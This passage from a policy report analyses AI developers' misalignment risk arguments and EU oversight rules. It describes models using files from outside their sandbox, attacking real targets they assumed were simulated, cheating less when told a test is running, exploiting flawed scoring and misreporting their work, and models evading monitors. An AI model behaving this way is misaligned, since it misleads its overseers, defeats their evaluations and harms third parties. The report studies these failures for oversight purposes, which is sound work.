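Claims 3 and 6 show how the argument reaches a low total risk from parts that are far from certain. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment and would attempt something catastrophic, and a 60% chance that safeguards would stop it. The risk is then 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. These figures are invented, because Anthropic states the claims in words rather than numbers.

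The multiplication is valid only if safeguards would stop 60% of the models that have already fooled the auditors. A model that can hide its aims during an audit may also be good at evading monitors. If safeguards would stop such a model only 20% of the time, the risk doubles to 1.6%.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. None of these is enough on its own to make hidden misalignment "very unlikely", and Anthropic thinks the experiments and the training review make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can justify a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons, but a model that recognised when it was being tested could weaken at least two of them.

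#### Which stages the rating covers

Anthropic treats use inside the company as more dangerous than use by customers. Claim 5 has separate parts for reversible and irreversible harm from internal use, and for the model quietly doing bad work across many research tasks. A single part covers harm from customers' use, and Anthropic argues there that a catastrophe is less likely than from internal use. This makes sense for misalignment, because a model that writes a company's code and helps train its successors has more opportunities for sabotage than one that answers customers' questions.

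The report also covers monitoring and isolation during training and tests, and a review before employees start using a model. It includes some unreleased models. The main analysis covers Mythos 5 and another model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2", and the report discusses other models more briefly.

So the rating for Mythos 5.2 relies on an argument that Anthropic built for an earlier model. Reusing the argument saves work and is reasonable if the differences between the models are small, but one difference was not. In August, Anthropic had acknowledged as a limitation of its argument that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Mythos 5.2 then voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, but left the rating unchanged.

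Much of the argument also relies on monitors catching what the tests miss. Anthropic has had to correct its evidence about monitoring before. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it clarified that staff had tried to defeat one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

### Whether results at one stage predict the next

Mythos 5.2 improved most clearly in tests of whether a model stays inside its sandbox, the closed environment where it is supposed to work. Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose and recorded how often the model used files or login details from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Pogorelec.

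The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large, but its implications for real use are less clear because the rate depends on the test, real tasks seldom present such opportunities for the behavior, and the model may have detected that it was being tested.

#### One model, three rates

Mythos 5 has been through several tests of similar behaviour. It left the weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios. In Anthropic's simulation of the malicious-package incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) during the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests in July.

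The 21% figure comes from only 43 runs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 11% and 35%. But chance cannot explain the gap between 21% and 80%. The tests differed in what the model was asked to do, how tempting the forbidden route was and what counted as a violation. The 3.1% rate therefore applies only to Mythos 5.2 on one set of scenarios, and a harder set might give 30%.

The July result also shows that an assessment before release can be a poor predictor of later behaviour. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's alignment risk "very low" the month before. The institute tested the model without its usual cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen quite the same behaviour, but alignment ratings are supposed to describe the model itself as well as its filters.

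#### From a test rate to a rate in use

Most real tasks give a model no chance to leave a sandbox. If one task in 10,000 offers that chance, customers and employees give the model 100 million tasks a year, and the model takes the chance 3.1% of the time, there would be 100,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.031 = 310 cases a year. At 39%, there would be 3,900.

If the fall in the test rate carried over to deployment, it would prevent thousands of incidents but still leave hundreds. The number of incidents depends just as much on the one-in-10,000 figure, which a developer can estimate only from monitoring because no test before release can measure it.

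#### What a model does when it suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Considering this possibility is weaker than believing it, and a careful model might raise it in every unusual task. Still, testers have very little evidence of how this model behaves when it has not considered that it might be in an evaluation.

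A simple formula shows how much this matters:

observed rate = (s × a) + ((1 − s) × b)

Here s is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, a is how often it misbehaves in those scenarios, and b is how often it misbehaves in the others. The 96% figure comes from a different test, but suppose s was also 96% in Anthropic's sandbox scenarios. If the model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, b would be 3.1% ÷ 0.04, or 77.5%. If suspicion made no difference to its behavior, b would be 3.1%. The result is compatible with any value of b from 3.1% to 77.5%.

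Suppose that a, the rate of misbehavior when the model suspects a test, is 2%. Then b, the rate when it doesn't, is 29.5%. If the model suspected a test in only 10% of comparable situations in real use, it would misbehave in about 27% of them. If it suspected a test in 90% of them, it would misbehave in just under 5%. So the 96% figure is most worrying if the model can tell tests from real use, since a model that suspected a test everywhere would at least behave consistently.

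Anthropic's measure of test awareness is lower. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity to see whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. They found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic has published a value for s in the formula, but not for a or b.

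If s is 43%, b can be at most 3.1% ÷ 0.57, or 5.4%. The upper limit on b is 77.5% under one measure of awareness and 5.4% under the other, so neither limit can be relied on until it is clear which measure describes the sandbox tests.

#### An attempt to measure the effect

In the days after Fable 5.2's release, one researcher tested whether telling the model it was being evaluated changed how often it cheated (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat, and added one sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that sentence added, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

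Fable 5.2 also cheated in almost none of the other honeypots. Its average cheating rate across the whole set was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But when the researcher gave it an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, it exploited them and misreported details of its solutions. The researcher tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5, and has mainly become better at avoiding obvious traps.

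If that is right, part of the improvement in published test results will not carry over to customers' work. One small experiment cannot establish how large that part is. But the experiment takes few enough resources that a developer could in principle repeat it across hundreds of environments before release, and doing so would give Anthropic a much stronger case for "low".

#### When suspicion makes behaviour worse

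Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 decided that real people and companies were part of a simulation, and attacked them. The UK AI Security Institute later recreated its own incident to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

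They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a developer could otherwise explain away any bad result. When the model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment than its bad behaviour is of misalignment.

Anthropic's instructions to Claude allow it to say that it suspects a test but ask it to behave as if the consequences might be real. If a model followed these instructions, the 96% figure would not be a concern. The incidents with Mythos 5 and the honeypot experiment with Fable 5.2 suggest that the two models do not yet follow them reliably and that they fail in opposite ways.

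#### OpenAI's models

OpenAI has the same problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that the company combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. These checks cover roughly the same stages as Anthropic's, and the monitoring has the advantage of showing how models behave during real work.

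Monitoring helps only where the company switches it on, which OpenAI had not done for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The UK AI Security Institute also reports that monitoring is becoming less dependable, because several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Developers are still relying on it more, because tests have become less informative.

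### What outside reviewers have said

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments without altering its conclusions.

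Because the reviewers did not examine the models or logs, a review of this kind can reveal gaps in an argument and conclusions that go beyond the evidence presented, but not whether that evidence is correct. Anthropic has since announced fuller access for independent evaluators, and METR expects to conduct its future reviews on different terms.

Reviews of the other two companies cover their policies rather than particular models. One review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes a higher security standard, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It finds the new governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

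The current version of OpenAI's framework drew mixed reactions when it appeared in 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises it for including the risk of misaligned models inside the company, but notes that OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work. If a company can decide later how good its safeguards have to be, its promise to use them commits it to little.

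In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific, named dangers that OpenAI can measure. This seriously limits its use for judging a model's overall risk, because a danger that nobody can measure well, such as large-scale manipulation or several small harms that reinforce each other, never enters the process and so doesn't affect the release decision. OpenAI can reply that measurable thresholds are harder to bend than general promises. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI research only partly supports that reply, because people disagreed about whether the threshold had been reached even though the company had set a number.

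## Who is responsible for the overall assessment and who checks it

By month 15, M's research team has run the quick checks during training and its safety team has run the full assessment. The security team guards the weights, the product team vets the experts, and another team reads the logs. Each team knows part of M's risk, so someone has to combine what the teams know. Otherwise, a warning can stay with one team, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

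### Four responsibilities inside the company

Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The last column follows the Code's examples.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A risk committee of the board |
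| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and running risk assessments | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | Internal auditors, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The heads of research and product are responsible for managing the risks because their work creates them. They also want M released on time, so in the Code's example the chief risk officer cannot run research or product development. Similarly, in banks, traders manage the risks they take, a separate department checks the traders, and internal auditors check both.

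Under Measure 8.2, the people with these responsibilities must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Information matters most for the overall judgement. For example, a chief risk officer who cannot see the logs of internal use has to rely on the research team's account of that stage. Measure 8.3 covers risk culture, meaning whether staff take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

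Measure 8.1 does not name a separate owner for the overall systemic risk. M's developer could make one manager responsible for cyberattacks and another for biological risk. Each could correctly report a risk below the 0.5% limit without anyone noticing that the total was 1.39%. The chief risk officer seems the best person to calculate the total, because that job covers every stage and has no launch deadline. The executives would still decide on release, but the board's risk committee should see the figure first.

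The developer has to describe in its Framework how it allocates responsibility. The yearly review under Measure 1.3 is a good time to check whether the allocation works. In the review, the developer considers how it develops and uses its models now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. It also lists each time it failed to follow the Framework, explains why, and plans corrections.

M's first yearly review is due in month 21. The review covers all the company's models, whereas a Model Report usually covers one. It could therefore reveal problems that no single report covers, such as a weak filter that several models share.

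### How the EU's study reads Commitment 8

The European Commission study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification.

The study uses the three common methods of legal interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law. Proportionality means a duty should not go further than its aim requires. *Effet utile* means reading a rule so that it has a practical effect.

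A useful test of these methods is whether M's head of research could also be its chief risk officer. The ordinary meaning of "monitoring" does not settle the question, because people can monitor their own work. The surrounding text counts against combining the two roles, since the Code's example keeps them separate. So does the purpose, because a check adds little when people check themselves. Proportionality might still allow a very small company to combine the roles. Under *effet utile*, a chief risk officer with the title but no access to test results would not be enough.

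The study also compares the three measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses this comparison and the legal analysis to derive priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A checklist makes it easier for the AI Office to ask every company the same questions. But good organisation only shows who accepted a risk and on what evidence. M's board could follow every item and still accept too many hospital attacks, because the company sets its own limit.

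### When outside evaluators have to be involved

The Code requires outside evaluators at some stages only.

| Stage | Are outside evaluators required? | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | No, quick checks can be entirely internal | Nothing guaranteed |
| Full assessment before release | Yes, for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Versions with few or no safeguards, information about the model, computing power, engineering support and normally 20 business days |
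| After release | Yes, an "adequate number" with free access | The most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the matching version with the fewest safeguards |
| Later full assessments | Yes, where the old results no longer hold | The same as before release |

One exception covers a model that is similarly safe or safer for the risk in question. The other applies if the company searches early and still cannot find qualified evaluators, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For M, a 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing takes about two months, so the developer would have to start by month 7, and even then would have no time to fix what the evaluators find.

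Evaluators also need different access at different stages. During training they need intermediate copies of the model, and during internal use, logs of what employees and agents do with it. Before release they need to test M both with and without its safeguards. An evaluator who sees only the API version in month 8 can check one estimate well but not the total.

#### Qualifications and independence

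The developer chooses its evaluators, so the AI Office needs a way to distinguish good evaluators from those that merely suit the developer. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators. It published the workshop report on 21 October, available on the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* page.

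The AI Office wants evaluators to be experts in the particular danger, skilled in testing for systemic risk, and free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants were broadly positive but raised concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops.

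Financial independence will probably be the hardest criterion to apply. Suppose one evaluator is excellent at testing models for hacking ability but gets 60% of its income from M's developer, while another has no ties to the developer but has never run a hacking test. If the AI Office added each evaluator's scores for qualification and independence, both might pass. Requiring a minimum score on each criterion would be better, because skill does not make up for having a reason to please the developer.

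### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". The European Commission's *Call for participants* uses the term for evaluations in which qualified outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

Embedded evaluators could fill the gap in the first row of the table above. They could watch M's internal use from month 6 instead of first seeing the model in month 8, and they could examine N, which its developer never releases. They might also hear about a near miss from the team that found it, even if the company's leaders had not understood it.

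Most of the details are still open. The AI Office asks whether evaluators should see training data, internal logs, monitoring systems and incident records, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. It asks whether they should stay continuously, for a fixed term or at intervals, and who would settle disputes about widening the scope of their work. It also asks what they could publish, when a company could delay or redact their findings, and whether a report should state whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

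The main danger is that evaluators who spend a year among a company's staff start to think like them or hope to be hired by them. The AI Office mentions cooling-off periods and rotation of individual evaluators as possible safeguards. Evaluators' right to publish matters as much, because an embedded evaluator would learn much more than METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report. The company would then have more reason to use a veto like the one Anthropic held during that review.

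Evaluations under the Code must be at least state of the art, so the AI Office could start to expect embedded evaluations if they became normal among leading developers. The workshop will not create a new duty by itself.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). National authorities enforce many other parts of the AI Act, but only the Commission supervises providers of these models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) lists the Commission's powers by article.

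| Article | Power | Example for M |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask for the tests behind the claim that only 10% of misuse attempts succeed |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it | Try to get past M's filters |
| 93 | Require the company to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Require stronger filters, or take M off the EU market |
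| 101 | Fine the company | Punish a false answer or a refusal to give access |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer even if the model is safe. This power matters for the overall assessment because the AI Office sees most of the evidence only through the company's own documents.

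Before ordering a measure under Article 93, the AI Office usually talks to the company in a "structured dialogue". The company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

A recall does little about a model that is not on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until a model's "retirement". But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a company can shut down one model and carry on with another. He wants regulators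 to clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. Such a restriction would address the cause of the summer's break-ins more directly than a recall.

### The first information requests

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August, which fits Virkkunen's statement.

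Virkkunen described questions on three safety topics:

- How companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI.
- How much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- How they monitor the use of their models after release.

The number of companies that received these questions is less clear. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, while some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. This is compatible with Mätzler's description, in which only providers of models with systemic risk got the additional questions on Article 55.

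Some leading developers were not in the first round because, Virkkunen explained, the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. According to Bot Mutiny, she announced later formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in Dublin in October, and again named security, external evaluation and monitoring. The requests are a preliminary step before a possible investigation and do not mean that a company has broken the law.

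The topics suggest that the AI Office takes continuous assessment seriously, because they span different stages of a model's life. Security matters as soon as the model's weights exist, since someone can steal them. Outside evaluators work mainly around release, and monitoring comes afterwards. A company that could describe only its tests from the month before release could say little about security or monitoring.

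But none of the topics Virkkunen listed is the overall systemic risk. A company could give a good answer on each and never explain how it combined them. The AI Office could close this gap by also asking who decided that the model's total risk was acceptable, and which stages, versions and harms that person's evidence covered. It could use the answer to check compliance with Commitment 8 and Measure 4.1 together, and a company would find it hard to hide that nobody had made the decision.

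### Companies that have not signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. The AI Act still binds Meta, which has to show in another way that it complies.

| | Company that signed | Company that did not |
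|---|---|---|
| Main legal duty | Article 55 | Article 55 |
| How it shows compliance | By following the Code | By methods it chooses and has to justify |
| Must it judge the overall systemic risk? | Yes, under Measure 4.1 | Article 55 contains no explicit test for the total |
| Must it use outside evaluators? | Yes, with exceptions | Article 55 does not mention them, though the Commission links them to its duty to assess and mitigate risk |
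| Does it have to send Model Reports? | Yes | No, but the AI Office can request its documentation |

In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies that have not signed the Code compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the differences. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, Muller and Teilhard De Chardin list potentially fewer audits and easier information requests among the benefits of signing. The Commission must also take into account a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

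Signing does not stop the regulator from getting involved, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in October. A company may have good reasons not to sign, such as a better method of its own, but not signing gives the public less assurance that it will assess aggregate risk. M's developer has promised to assess the model's overall risk and can be held to that promise. If it had not signed, the AI Office would first have to argue that Article 55 requires such an assessment. The argument is reasonable, since a company can hardly assess a model's systemic risks properly while ignoring how they combine, but no court has tested it.

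### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people on 28 July. Two days later, Soares reported that, according to a Commission official, the whole AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that more than 40 people worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The figures for evaluation and safety staff differ little, whereas the experts who led the drafting of the Code had asked for 100.

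How fast the office will grow is less certain. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that it was expanding by 38 people. Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

By a rough calculation, the unit's 36 people could retest about ten models a year, or one for every four Model Reports. If each person works 220 days a year, the unit has 7,920 working days. Suppose ten companies each send four reports a year and reading each report properly takes 30 days of staff time, or 1,200 days in total. If half of the remaining 6,720 days goes on incidents, investigations and guidance, 3,360 are left for testing. Retesting one model takes 320 days if four people each spend 20 days on each of the four compulsory risks.

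That is far too few to repeat the companies' work, but it might be enough to deter them from reporting dishonestly. If the unit chose reports at random, a company that understated its risks in all four would have a 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% chance that at least one would be checked. The companies and their outside evaluators would do most of the testing, and the AI Office would look for false or incomplete claims. In Soares's July article, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI makes the related argument that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

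The AI Office also has help. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and employees can report violations through a new whistleblower tool, which the Code's drafters had called for. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September and was testing both.

Spot checks give much weaker protection against a single bad decision. A dangerous model would have only a one-in-four chance of being retested, probably after people had started using it. Outside evaluators can add some protection before release, but the developer chooses them and controls much of what they see. If the developer left a version of M out of its documents, its evaluators and the AI Office could both miss it, because their checks and the developer's own would all start from the same incomplete list.

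Politicians have also criticised the pace of enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Brando Benifei wants the Commission to give the office more resources, expertise and political backing.

The case for more staff is much stronger if the number of models grows. The Code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. With 200 reports a year instead of 40, reading them would take 6,000 of the unit's 7,920 days. If half of the remaining days again went to other work, the unit could retest three models a year, and the company with four misleading reports would have only a 6% chance of having one of them checked. The Commission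 could avoid this by hiring more people or by raising the threshold so that the rules cover fewer models. Raising the threshold would be cheaper, but it would also exclude some models that are dangerous for reasons other than their training compute.
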